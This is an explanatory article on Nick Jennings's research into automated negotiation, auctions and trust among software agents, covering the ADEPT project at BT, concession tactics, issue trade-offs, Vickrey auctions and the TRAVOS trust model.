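# Nick Jennings's research on automated negotiation and mechanism design among software agents

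## The problem and the 2001 framework for automated negotiation

Automated negotiation is the part of computer science that studies how programs can reach agreements when none of them can give the others orders. These programs are called agents because they act on their own in some environment to meet objectives that someone has set for them. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Agents with different principals are usually self-interested, which in this field means only that each pursues its own principal's objectives and not the good of the group. They may still need each other. For example, if one principal sells a service and another wants it by Thursday, their agents have to agree on a price, a date and perhaps a penalty for lateness.

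Nick Jennings, a British computer scientist, began working on this problem at Queen Mary in London in the 1990s, moved to Southampton and later to Imperial College, and has headed Loughborough University since 2021. IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, gave him its 2026 Award for Research Excellence for "seminal contributions to the field of multi-agent systems", which are systems in which several agents interact. The citation highlights coordination algorithms and human-agent teamwork but does not mention negotiation, which Loughborough's official profile, *Professor Nick Jennings*, lists first among his three main contributions. Another of the three is cooperation, including ways of forming coalitions, groups of agents that act together and gain a joint value. The profile lists 500 co-authors. Jennings wrote the 2001 paper that set out the framework for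 negotiation with Peyman Faratin, Alessio Lomuscio, Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Carles Sierra.

### Bargaining inside a telephone company

Much of the framework grew out of a practical project. In the 1990s Jennings's group and the research laboratories of British Telecom (BT) built ADEPT (Advanced Decision Environment for Process Tasks) and tried it on BT's process for quoting customers a price for a new network. Staff took the customer's details, then worked out what the customer needed while an outside firm vetted the customer. Lawyers checked that the service was legal. It was illegal, for example, to send unauthorised encrypted messages across France. Surveyors might visit the site, and designers then drew up the network and costed it. The researchers simplified the real process, which had 38 tasks and nine choice points.

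A conventional program would run these steps from one central script. In *Agent-Based Business Process Management*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues considered this a poor fit for the company because each department controlled its own resources and kept its information in its own format. They gave each department an agent. An agent that needed a service from another could not "simply instruct" it to begin, so the two had to agree on a contract first. In one sample contract, the design department's agent agrees to design and cost networks on demand between 9:00 and 18:00, up to 35 times, taking no more than 320 minutes each time, at a price of 35 per job and with a penalty of 30 for every breach. Only the surveyors' agent, which sat under the design department's, could not refuse outright, though it could make counter-offers.

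The case for bargaining is harder to dispute with the outside vetting firms, which did not share an employer as departments of one company do. *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000) describes a version of the system with nine agents, three of them for competing vetting firms. The agent for BT's London customer-handling office would pay between £1 and £20 for a check, and one firm's agent would do the job for no less than £3. The £20 and the £3 are reservation values, meaning the worst value of an issue, such as price, that an agent will accept. Any price from £3 to £20 would have suited both, but neither agent knew that, because each kept its limit private. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings made this ignorance a premise of their model in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. In the model, an agent does not know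 the other side's utilities (numbers that measure how good an outcome is for an agent), its constraints, or whether any agreement is possible.

In an example run, the London agent approached all three firms at once. The firm with the shortest deadline conceded fastest and won the contract. After London turned down the second firm, it accepted an offer from BT's Edinburgh office. The third firm could not supply its verdicts in the form London needed and got no deal.

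ADEPT was a prototype, with field trials planned. Jennings and colleagues did not compare it with a conventional system, which they estimated would take several person-years to build, and they had to do a lot of fine-tuning to make the agents bargain well. They also found that users could not easily tell why the agents had done something, or whom to hold responsible when the result was poor, so they added an agent that recorded the negotiations and displayed them on screen. The project is good evidence that such a system could be built, but only weakly supports the claim that it was better than the alternatives.

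### The parts of a negotiation

In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) proposed a general way to describe cases like this one. They define negotiation broadly, as the process by which a group of agents reaches an agreement they all accept, and divide any negotiation into a protocol, a negotiation object and the agents' decision models.

The protocol is the set of rules for who may say or offer what, and when. The negotiation object is the set of issues to settle, which may be price alone or hundreds of issues covering quality, timing, penalties and conditions. Protocols differ in how much they let agents change the negotiation object. Under the strictest, an agent can only accept or reject a fixed offer. A looser protocol lets it change the values of the issues, and the loosest lets it add or remove issues, as when a car dealer adds a year's free insurance to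 close a sale. An agent's decision model is the machinery it uses to choose its moves, and its strategy is how it chooses them within the protocol.

The importance of each part varies. In some auctions, an agent has almost nothing to work out because the rules give it a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other no matter what the other agents do. The agent bids up to its true reservation value and then stops. Under freer rules, no such strategy exists, and the agent with the better decision model gets more.

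Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each issue adds a dimension, so a contract over price and delivery date is a point on a plane. Each agent has a region of the space where it would accept a deal, and usually some way of rating the points inside it. The agents take turns suggesting points, or whole regions, until they find a point that enough of them accept or the protocol ends the search. No deal is possible if the regions do not overlap, but the regions can move during the talks as circumstances change or one agent persuades another. The agents can also add issues, and therefore dimensions, as they negotiate.

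At a minimum, a negotiating agent must be able to make a proposal and respond to one. A Dutch auction barely requires even this, because the auctioneer calls out falling prices and silence counts as refusal. When agents negotiate over several issues, a refusal without explanation is nearly useless. The proposer doesn't learn what was wrong with the offer or how far it was from being acceptable, and can only keep trying other proposals in the hope that one will be accepted.

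Better feedback comes in two forms. A critique comments on parts of the proposal, for instance that the price is fine but the delivery date is too late. A counter-proposal is a different offer that suits its sender better. For example, an agent asked for service X might offer to supply it in return for service Z. The other side has to infer the sender's constraints from a counter-proposal, whereas a critique states them. But a counter-proposal usually gives more detail, since it identifies a specific deal that its sender would accept.

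### Game theory and its limits

The framework itself does not tell anyone which protocol to write or how an agent should play it. Jennings and colleagues compare three approaches to those questions: game theory, heuristics and argumentation. Game theory, the branch of economics that studies interactions between self-interested agents, is the oldest of them. A designer can use it to find a good strategy under given rules. A designer can also use it to choose the rules, so that self-interested agents produce an outcome with desired properties, and this is mechanism design. The 2001 paper lists seven properties that one might want:

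- Guaranteed success: the agents are certain to reach agreement eventually.
- Maximum social welfare: the outcome gives the highest possible sum of the agents' utilities.
- Pareto efficiency: no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.
- Individual rationality: following the protocol is in each agent's own interest.
- Stability: every agent has an incentive to behave in a particular way. The best-known kind is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.
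- Simplicity: an agent can easily work out its best strategy.
- Distribution: the protocol has no single point of failure, such as a lone arbitrator, and ideally needs few messages.

Even a simple protocol can be proved to have some of these properties. The paper's example is the monotonic concession protocol, from *Rules of Encounter*, a 1994 book by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin. IFAAMAS (2026), the international foundation for research on agents, credits that book with bringing game theory and mechanism design into a field that had mostly assumed agents with a common goal. In the protocol, two agents make proposals at the same time, in rounds. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes by making a new offer that is worse for itself and, under this protocol, better for the other agent. The talks succeed when one agent's proposal gives the other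 at least as much as the other is asking for. If both agents repeat their last proposals in the same round, the talks fail and both get nothing.

Which of them should give way? The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's answer was the agent with more to lose from a breakdown. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, gives the formula. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is

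(utility of its own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) ÷ utility of its own proposal.

The agent with the lower score concedes just enough to make the other agent concede next. If the scores are equal, both concede.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 in whole units, and each values only the amount it receives. A demands 8, which leaves 2 for B, and B demands 7, which leaves 3 for A.

| A demands | B demands | A's score | B's score | Who concedes |
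|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | (8−3)/8 = 0.625 | (7−2)/7 = 0.714 | A |
| 6 | 7 | (6−3)/6 = 0.5 | (7−4)/7 = 0.43 | B |
| 6 | 5 | (6−5)/6 = 0.17 | (5−4)/5 = 0.2 | A |
| 5 | 5 | – | – | agreement |

In the opening round, A lowers its demand to 6 rather than 7, because a demand of 7 would put both scores at 0.57 and require both agents to concede. At 6, only B has to concede.

Endriss, following the economist John Harsanyi, interprets the score as the largest risk of failure that an agent can sensibly run. At the start, A can accept B's proposal and get 3 for certain, or hold out for 8 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is better as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 0.625, because at that chance its expected value is 0.375 × 8 = 3, the same as accepting. It follows algebraically that the agent with the lower score is always the one whose proposal has the lower product of the two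 utilities. A's opening demand has a product of 8 × 2 = 16 and B's has 7 × 3 = 21, so A moves. Each concession therefore raises the product, and the agents end at the deal where it is highest, which is Pareto efficient. Here, that product is 5 × 5 = 25.

Jennings and colleagues find it striking that such a simple and intuitive protocol has provable properties, but they also point out that the Zeuthen strategy is not in equilibrium, because an agent can gain by departing from it at the last step. Suppose two agents are dividing 11, and each demands 6 and offers the other 5. Their scores are equal, so under the strategy both lower their demands to 5. Each proposal is then acceptable to the other side, and a coin toss decides between them, giving each agent an expected 5.5. But if A keeps demanding 6 while B drops to 5, A gets 6 for certain. B can reason in the same way, and if both keep demanding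 6, both get nothing. The agents could randomise at the last step, but Endriss notes that this gives up the guarantee of efficiency.

The other complaint is that an agent may have to evaluate its utility many times in each round, and that number grows exponentially with the number of issues. This hardly matters when the agents are dividing one sum, but ten issues with five possible values each allow almost ten million deals.

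Endriss also describes Rosenschein and Zlotkin's simpler protocol for the stability problem, in which each agent submits a single proposal and the one with the higher product of utilities wins. This protocol is both stable and efficient, but computing the products requires knowing both agents' utilities. The Zeuthen strategy requires the same knowledge, because an agent must compare its own score with its opponent's. The vetting firms in ADEPT would not have disclosed their utilities.

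Jennings and colleagues raise three general objections to game theory as a basis for automated negotiation. First, the theory assumes that an agent can say how good each outcome is, yet people struggle even to rank outcomes consistently, let alone put numbers on them. This matters little when someone wants a particular CD as cheaply as possible, but a great deal when a contract has many issues. Second, game theorists have produced many specialised models but no general one. They quote one game theorist, Ken Binmore, on how a small change in the rules of a game can overturn the conclusions about it. Third, the models often assume unlimited computation and full knowledge of the possible deals. Chess, for example, has a solution in principle, but knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone find it.

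The group still thought game theory had much to offer where a designer can describe the agents' preferences and possible strategies, as is most clearly the case in auctions.

For the rest they turned to heuristics, rules of thumb that search only part of the space and look for a good deal instead of the best one. The resulting deals are often worse than they could have been, and nobody can predict how the agents will behave, so designers have to test them at length in simulation. Heuristics address the objection about computation, and they let an agent bargain without knowing its opponent's utilities. They help much less with the problem of specifying preferences, because the heuristic agents that Jennings, Faratin and Sierra built still rate every offer with a utility function that someone has to supply.

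### Argumentation

Agents that exchange only offers cannot justify their positions or try to change the other side's mind. They cannot explain, for example, that the law forbids a company to sell a product to a particular customer, or that an item is out of stock until next month. Argumentation-based negotiation lets agents attach reasons to their proposals and refusals. Jennings and colleagues identify three common kinds of persuasive argument: threats of something bad if the other agent refuses, rewards promised if it accepts, and appeals to some reason for preferring one option over another.

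An argument can change the other agent's region of acceptable deals or how that agent rates the deals within it. In the paper's example, a car dealer raises the value of an offer by adding a stereo. Pointing out the car's unusual security features gives the buyer a new dimension on which to judge it, and convincing the buyer that security matters more than speed changes the weights on the existing dimensions. Widening the region can make a deal possible where none was before, and changing the ratings can speed up a deal because the other agent stops contesting an issue. Explaining a refusal also saves time, since it can rule out a whole area of the space of possible deals, while a counter-proposal usually marks only a single point.

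This approach also goes furthest towards meeting the objection about preferences. If a buyer does not yet know how much it values security, a method that requires that preference in advance cannot proceed, whereas an argument may help the buyer form it during the negotiation.

Negotiating with arguments requires more machinery. In the design that Jennings and colleagues favoured, an agent that puts forward an argument switches from the negotiation protocol to a separate protocol for arguing, and returns to bargaining when the argument ends. The design uses a logic that lets agents handle contradictory statements, which any argument will produce, and resolve conflicts between them. The group had a working implementation in which agents reached joint plans by arguing. Two difficulties remained. The argument protocols that the group knew of built in a fixed attitude about what counts as persuasive,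 so the agents argued rather rigidly. And no one had a usable rule for when an agent should stop making offers and start an argument.

Agents may also lie. A seller's agent may falsely report that an item is out of stock to sell a more expensive one. The paper advises the recipient to judge an argument on its merits and then adjust for how credible it seems. That is sensible, but credibility is hard to estimate, especially when the agent is dealing with a stranger. Lying is less of a problem with offers, because the recipient can check an offer's terms against its own preferences without believing anything about the sender's reasons.

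Because constructing and evaluating arguments takes effort, the six authors expected agents that argue to remain "a small, though important, class of automated negotiators". In *Argumentation-based negotiation*, a 2004 review co-written with Jennings, Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues argued for such agents by listing ways in which preferences can be missing or flawed. An agent may have no preferences yet, hold incoherent ones, or prefer a brand of car because it falsely believes the brand is safer. They then described what an arguing agent needs, including external elements such as shared languages and a store of past statements, and internal ways to evaluate, generate and select arguments. They acknowledged that such models are typically more complex than the alternatives.

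## How an agent decides what to offer

An agent that only exchanges offers has no other way to influence its opponent, so its designer needs a rule for choosing the next offer. Faratin and colleagues published one in 1998, building on the needs of the ADEPT agents. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings had already set out most of it in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, with some proofs but no experiment.

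### Scores, limits and deadlines

The three researchers borrowed their scoring method from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. For each issue, an agent has a function V that rates every acceptable value between 0 and 1, and a weight w for how much the issue matters. The weights add up to 1. The score of a contract x is then

V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ).

On most issues the two sides want opposite things. For example, a buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one. Where they want the same thing, they can agree on it at once and drop it from the talks. Raiffa describes a police union and a city hall that discovered while bargaining that both wanted the police commissioner fired.

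Raiffa also showed how to compute an efficient contract from the two sides' scoring functions, but this requires both sides to disclose them. The agents in the 1998 model keep theirs private, as in ADEPT, so each can only look for the deal that scores highest for itself before its own deadline.

When an offer arrives, the agent first works out the counter-offer it would send next. It accepts if it scores the incoming offer higher than that counter-offer, and otherwise sends the counter-offer. If its deadline has passed, it withdraws. The planned counter-offer usually becomes less favourable to the agent as time passes, so the agent may accept an offer it would have refused earlier.

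### Tactics

Everything now depends on how the agent works out its counter-offer. It does this with tactics, each of which computes a value for one issue from a single consideration. In time-dependent tactics, the consideration is how much of the time before the deadline has gone. A buyer bargaining over price offers

min + a(t)(max − min), where a(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/tmax)^(1/b).

Here min and max are the ends of the buyer's acceptable range, t is the time elapsed and tmax is the deadline. The constant k fixes the opening offer, and b the shape of the curve. A seller uses the same curve in reverse, starting high and coming down. For a buyer with a range of 10 to 20 and k = 0, the offers are:

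| Time used | b = 0.1 (Boulware) | b = 1 (linear) | b = 10 (Conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.00 | 11.00 | 17.94 |
| 50% | 10.01 | 15.00 | 19.33 |
| 90% | 13.49 | 19.00 | 19.90 |
| 100% | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

A Boulware agent concedes little until time has almost run out, while a Conceder concedes to its limit almost immediately. The Boulware buyer in the table makes about two thirds of its total concession in the last tenth of the time. Sierra and colleagues presumed that a Boulware agent would have a narrow range, so its last offer would still be close to its first.

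Resource-dependent tactics base offers on a resource other than time that can run short. In ADEPT, the most important resource was the number of agents on the other side. One version sets a(t) = k + (1 − k)e^(−r), where r is the amount of the resource left. With k = 0 and the same price range, a buyer talking to one seller offers about 13.68, and a buyer talking to three offers about 10.50. Another version keeps the time-dependent curve but moves the deadline. The buyer allows itself more time if there are more sellers, and less time if its exchanges with them have already run longer.

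An imitative agent copies its opponent's concessions. It can match them as a percentage, match them in pounds, or average them over several moves. In one of the researchers' examples, a buyer raises its offer from £10 to £12, and a seller that had asked for £25 lowers its price by the same £2, to £23. When an agent matches in pounds, it can also add a small random amount, which may help if the talks are stuck.

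When the seller matches the buyer's percentage concessions, its reply multiplied by the buyer's latest offer always gives the same number, and Sierra and colleagues used this to work out when such talks converge. If the buyer opens at 10 and the seller replies with 25, that number is 250, and the two prices meet at its square root, about 15.8. A time-dependent buyer whose limit is 20 will reach that price, provided the seller's limit is no higher than 15.8. If the buyer's limit is 15, the seller never goes below 250/15, or about 16.7, and they reach no deal. Two imitators can bargain forever if neither has a deadline. Two time-dependent agents with the same deadline and overlapping ranges always reach agreement, because each is offering its limit by the deadline.

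An agent can use several tactics at once. If the seller above also has a time-dependent tactic that suggests £24, and gives it three times the weight of the imitative one, it will ask for 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 23 = £23.75. In this model, a strategy is how these weights change during the negotiation. An agent could start with all the weight on a Boulware tactic and gradually shift it to a Conceder tactic as the deadline approaches. It can also use a different mixture of tactics for each issue, or change the weights in one negotiation in response to events in another.

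### The 1998 experiment

The model permits an infinite number of tactics and doesn't specify which to use, so Faratin and colleagues ran a tournament. One buyer and one seller bargained over price alone, and their acceptable price ranges always overlapped. Each agent used a single tactic, drawn from one of nine families: Boulware, linear and Conceder, three resource-dependent ones that treated the length of the exchange as the resource, and three imitative ones. Faratin and colleagues tested all nine against each other in 200 random environments with long deadlines and 200 with short ones. An agent that failed to reach a deal scored zero.

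In early runs the buyers unexpectedly did better than the sellers, partly because some agents imitated their opponent's concessions by matching the percentage. A 10% concession takes 2 off a seller's price of 20 but adds only 1 to a buyer's price of 10, so imitation lowered prices faster than it raised them. The rest of the advantage came from the buyer always bidding first. The difference disappeared once the researchers chose the first bidder at random and left out the imitators. For the main experiment, they put the imitators back and kept the random start.

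When time was plentiful, the linear tactic and the resource-dependent tactics that behaved much like it did best, with the imitative tactics close behind. The researchers had predicted that firm tactics would win. Boulware agents got very good prices when they made a deal, but they made far fewer. Results improved when the researchers tried Boulware tactics with larger values of b, which are less rigid.

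Short deadlines cut the number of deals for most tactics, but least for the conceders. As predicted, the conceders also overtook the Boulware agents on utility, though the linear tactic still ranked first. Two of the resource-dependent tactics did much worse because they ignored the deadline and kept conceding at their usual pace. The imitators stayed near the top in both conditions but never beat the best of the other tactics.

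Faratin and colleagues also put a tax on every message. Boulware agents sent the most messages and Conceders the fewest, and Conceders did better than Boulware agents after the tax. Holding out may therefore be the worse strategy when each message reduces an agent's gains.

A seller also did better by opening near the top of its range than near the bottom, provided the deadline was reasonably long and the buyer opened low. A seller's low opening offer was often already within the buyer's acceptable range, so the buyer got the benefit. But high openings made talks longer, and Boulware sellers that opened high made fewer deals.

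The linear result is an average over nine families that all appeared equally often, so it may not hold for a different mix of opponents. The researchers blamed the mix of opponents for the failure of their prediction. A Boulware agent that meets mostly Conceders, for example, should do very well. The experiment also left out negotiations over several issues and mixed strategies, which were the model's main attraction.

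### Trading one issue for another

Agents that bargain over several issues can do better by trading one issue against another than by conceding. For example, a buyer might pay more for faster delivery, and the seller might prefer that deal too. The 1998 tactics cannot look for such trades because they treat each issue separately and only make concessions. *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) added an algorithm that looks for them.

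A buyer might give price a weight of 0.25 and delivery 0.75, and a seller the reverse. Both rate the contract under discussion at 0.5 on each issue, so each has a total score of 0.5. If the buyer gives up price entirely, its score falls by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. To make up the loss, its rating for delivery must rise by 0.125/0.75, or one sixth, to two thirds, which returns its score to 0.5. The new offer is much better for the seller, whose ratings are now 1 on price and one third on delivery, for a total of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.83.

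The buyer doesn't know the seller's weights, so the algorithm considers only contracts that keep the buyer's own score fixed and chooses the one most similar to the seller's last offer. The seller evidently found that offer acceptable, so a similar one has a fair chance of being accepted. The similarity between two contracts is the average of their similarity on each issue, weighted by the buyer's guess at how much each issue matters to the seller.

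Checking every contract would take too long, so the algorithm starts from the seller's last offer and moves in steps towards the score the buyer wants to keep. At each step it generates random contracts, all slightly better for the buyer than the current one, and keeps whichever is most similar to the seller's offer. The average running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

A wrong guess about the seller's weights can lead the buyer to make an offer that is much worse for the seller. Suppose the seller's last offer asked for its best possible price and a delivery date that the buyer rates at only 0.2. If the buyer guesses equal weights, the most similar contract is the one worked out above, and the seller scores 0.83. But if the buyer believes that the seller puts 0.9 on delivery and 0.1 on price, the algorithm makes the opposite exchange, in which the buyer gets its best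 possible price and concedes on delivery until its own rating of the date falls to a third. The buyer still scores 0.5, but the seller now scores 0.25 × 2/3, or about 0.17.

The same pattern appeared in the 2002 tests with four issues: price, quality, time and penalty. The player making the offer put half its weight on quality, while its opponent put half on price. Faratin and colleagues gave the algorithm the opponent's exact weights, only their correct order, equal weights, or wrong weights. The correct order worked about as well as the exact weights, but this is weak evidence because the approximate weights could not differ much from the true ones. Wrong weights clearly gave the worst results. Faratin and colleagues advise assuming equal weights unless one knows at least the order.

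Sometimes the order is easy to guess. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs*, an earlier version of the work, give the example of an oil company negotiating with an ecologist, who will presumably care more about pollution than about the cost of production.

The algorithm also had to search enough random contracts at each step. With 40 steps and only five contracts at each, the opponent gained little or even lost. Searching 100 contracts per step made the offers much better, but searching 200 barely improved them further.

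In a second set of tests, two agents bargained for up to 20 offers each with equal weights. The "smart" agents made trade-offs until the two sides stopped getting closer, then lowered their target by 0.05 and continued. Others alternated between making trade-offs and conceding, chose between the two at random, or only conceded. Two smart agents achieved the highest joint score but needed 19 rounds. A smart agent paired with an alternating one reached a joint score of 1.27 in 14 rounds, while two random ones scored 0.99. According to the paper, these figures come from single runs, so small differences between pairings mean little.

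A high joint score also matters more to some agents than to others. The researchers were thinking partly of agents from the same organisation, such as BT's departments, which have reason to care about each other's results. A self-interested agent might instead exploit the method by making extreme offers, since the algorithm steers towards the opponent's last offer. The researchers note in the 2002 paper that a seller who starts at £40 should do better than one who starts at £20.

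### Settling issues together or one by one

Shaheen Fatima, Michael Wooldridge and Jennings used game theory to study whether two agents bargaining over several issues should negotiate them as one package or settle each separately, when both have deadlines and lose value through delay.

An agent can find the equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the deadline. Suppose the buyer and seller from the last example have two rounds. The buyer makes an offer in the first and the seller in the second, when any deal is worth only half as much to both. In the second round the seller can demand everything, because the buyer will otherwise get nothing. The buyer's first offer must therefore give the seller at least half of the most it could get.

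If they settle the issues separately, the buyer has to concede half the range on price and half on delivery, and both score 0.5. In a package, the seller only needs a total of 0.5, so the buyer can choose the concessions that lower its own score least. It gives up two thirds of the price range, which is worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 to the seller, and keeps all of delivery. The buyer then scores 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75, or about 0.83, and the seller still scores 0.5.

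Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that the package deal is the best procedure for each agent and, unlike the alternatives, leads to Pareto efficient deals, though it is harder to compute. To find the concession that loses it the least utility, the buyer must know the seller's weights, or at least how likely various weights are. The similarity algorithm needs only a guess at these weights, but its offers aren't guaranteed to be the best reply to any strategy the seller might use.

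### Are the concession curves arbitrary?

One objection to the 1998 tactics is that the theory gives no reason to choose these particular curves. Faratin and colleagues said that one could define others, and a designer who uses theirs still has to choose b. The tournament helps only if its opponents resemble those an agent will meet.

Other researchers then tested their own agents against these tactics. In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag, Jennings and colleagues (2013) complain that many strategies had faced only simple opponents of this kind and not the best available. The results were also hard to compare because everyone used a different set-up. The international competition for negotiating agents, whose 2011 edition the paper analyses, was meant to fix this by giving researchers a common test. It also addressed the problem of negotiating in real time. An agent that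 thinks for longer about each offer has less time left before its deadline, and if the value of a deal falls with time, the delay also makes any deal worth less to it.

Tim Baarslag's 2014 doctoral thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop*, separates a negotiating agent into a bidding strategy, a model of the opponent and a rule for accepting offers. Baarslag and others also found a more direct answer to the complaint about arbitrary curves, which is to compute the sequence of offers with the highest expected payoff given what the agent believes about its opponent.

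A simple case shows how this works. A buyer will pay up to 20 and thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20. There is time for four offers, delay costs nothing, and the seller takes the first offer that meets its limit. The buyer's expected gain is the sum, over the four offers, of

(chance that this offer is the first to meet the limit) × (20 − offer).

Raising an offer makes a deal at that step more likely, but the buyer then pays more to sellers who would have accepted less. The expected gain is highest when each offer is halfway between the offers before and after it, treating 10 as the offer before the first and 20 as the offer after the last. The best offers are therefore 12, 14, 16 and 18, which give an expected gain of 4. The 1998 curves, read at each quarter of the time with k = 0, give 3.75 for the linear tactic, 1.18 for the Conceder tactic and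 0.53 for the Boulware tactic.

In this case, the justification for conceding steadily depends on the buyer's beliefs, not on which agents entered a tournament. With time for only two offers, the same buyer should offer 13.3 and then 16.7. If it instead thinks the seller's limit is more likely to be high, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at 10, it should offer 15.2 and then 17.8.

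The assumption about the seller is weak because a seller that expects a higher offer next has reason to refuse the current one, even if it meets the seller's limit. An agent can account for this only by modelling how the other side chooses its moves, which requires much of the information that the 1998 model was designed to do without.

An agent can also learn its strategy from experience. Renting (2024) argues that hand-designed rules work well in specific situations but carry over poorly to others, and instead trained agents across many negotiations. The learned strategies also worked against opponents and in scenarios that the agents had not encountered during training.

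## Auctions, trust and coalitions

A bargaining strategy can stop working well once the other side finds a better one. A designer who controls the rules can instead try to make honesty the most profitable choice for every agent. Jennings and his collaborators began working on this kind of mechanism design in the early 2000s, and continued to design bidding agents for markets whose rules they could not change.

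### The second-price auction

The classic example of such rules is the Vickrey auction. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to one bidder. The bidder's own bid affects whether it wins, but the price it pays depends only on the other bids. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, in which case the bidder pays more than the item is worth to it. Bidding 7 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10, in which case the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 10 is therefore a dominant strategy.

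The auction also works in reverse for awarding contracts, as Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009) explain in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest price. If the three vetting firms in ADEPT bid their true costs of £3, £5 and £8, the first would win and receive £5. Overstating its cost could lose it the job but could not raise its payment. BT's London agent would pay £2 more than the winner's cost, but neither side would need to plan a concession curve or guess the other's limit.

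Designers can concentrate on truthful rules of this kind because of the revelation principle. If agents would reach an outcome by playing strategically under some set of rules, a designer can reach the same outcome with rules under which agents only report their private information and do best by reporting it truthfully.

### Bidding in a continuous market

Stock exchanges such as NASDAQ use variants of a different format, the continuous double auction. Buyers and sellers can make offers at any time, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. In the version most researchers study, the trade price is halfway between the two. A buyer's own bid therefore affects what it pays, so bidding its true limit can cost it money, and nobody knows of a dominant strategy.

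In *Strategic Bidding in Continuous Double Auctions*, Vytelingum, Cliff and Jennings (2008) designed an agent that adjusts how aggressively it bids, a strategy they called adaptive aggressiveness (AA). The agent estimates the going price from the last five trades, giving more weight to recent ones. A neutral buyer aims for that price. A more aggressive buyer aims higher, up to its own limit, to improve its chance of trading, and a more passive one aims lower in the hope of a bargain.

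If the latest trade was at or below the buyer's target price, the buyer could have traded too, so it becomes less aggressive. It becomes more aggressive if the trade was above the target or if another buyer bids at or above the target. A slower learning process controls how sharply the target moves in response, so that the agent reacts quickly when prices are swinging and changes little once they settle. The buyer then bids a third of the way from the best current bid to its target. For example, with a best bid of 2.40 and a target of 3.00, it bids 2.60. It accepts any asking price at or below its target.

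The researchers compared AA with two leading strategies, ZIP and GDX. A ZIP agent learns what profit margin to demand, while a GDX agent estimates how likely the market is to accept each offer and chooses the most profitable one. Ten buyers and ten sellers traded one unit each per day, over 2,500 runs. The researchers measured efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. When market conditions were stable and all traders used the same strategy, efficiency was 0.997 with AA, 0.990 with GDX and 0.982 with ZIP.

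These differences are small partly because the market itself accounts for much of the score. Agents that bid at random, but never at a loss, already reach about 0.957. AA had a larger advantage in a simulated market based on a period of sharp falls in Google's share price in 2007, where it beat GDX by 5.2% and ZIP by 3.3%. But when the going price jumped from 3 to 4 overnight, AA did slightly worse than both rivals on the first day, because it was still relying on its old estimate, and overtook them later.

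Vytelingum and colleagues also asked which strategy would spread if buyers and sellers kept switching to whatever earned more. They report a probability above 85% that AA would take over in every environment they considered, but their appendix gives a figure of 77.6% against GDX in one market. These probabilities are the shares of possible starting mixtures of strategies from which AA takes over, so they assume that every mixture is equally likely. Cliff later retested AA in markets with more realistic changes in conditions and found, in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, that it did not dominate its rivals there. A trader in such a market has to take account of its rivals' strategies, which a bidder in a Vickrey auction can ignore.

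### Estimating trust from experience

A Vickrey auction gives contractors a reason to be honest about their costs, but it doesn't ensure that the winner does the job. An agent therefore needs some way to judge how reliable another agent is. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, treat trust as an estimated probability that the other agent will do what it promised. Before any dealings, the estimate assumes that every level of reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After m kept promises and n broken ones, it becomes

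(m + 1) ÷ (m + n + 2).

With no history, this gives 0.5. After eight kept promises and two broken ones, it gives 9/12 = 0.75, and after 80 kept and 20 broken, it gives about 0.79.

The larger record also gives the agent more confidence in its estimate. The model defines confidence as the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 58% after ten dealings and 99% after a hundred. If confidence is below a set threshold, the agent asks others about their experience and adds their counts of kept and broken promises to its own.

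These witnesses may lie, and a liar can give its report more weight by inventing past dealings. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent estimates reliability at 0.66 based on about 820 dealings. A witness that reports 0.5 from about 400 dealings lowers the combined estimate to 0.61. If the witness instead claims about 10,000 dealings, the estimate falls to 0.51.

An agent using TRAVOS adjusts each witness's report according to that witness's past accuracy. Suppose a witness says that a contractor is 90% reliable. The agent looks up earlier occasions when the same witness gave a figure between 80% and 100%, and counts how often those contractors then kept their promises to the agent itself. It uses these counts to calculate the probability that such reports are accurate. The lower the probability, the further it moves the new figure towards 50%. If the probability is 0.25, the 90% becomes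 50% + 0.25 × 40% = 60%. The agent also treats the report as based on fewer dealings than the witness claimed.

The closest rival system ignored witnesses who disagreed strongly with the majority, which works only if most witnesses are honest. Teacy and colleagues compared it with TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses, where the liars reported the opposite of the truth. When half the witnesses lied, both systems did better than a baseline agent that assumed a reliability of 0.5 for everyone. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as its rival and improved with experience. When all the witnesses lied, both did worse than the baseline, though TRAVOS was less affected. The rival had a small advantage when the witnesses were merely imprecise and the agent had little experience of them.

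Even when half the witnesses were honest, an agent that had dealt with each witness 10 times had not yet learned to ignore the liars completely, and for a time it did worse than if it had relied only on its own experience. This problem disappeared after 20 dealings.

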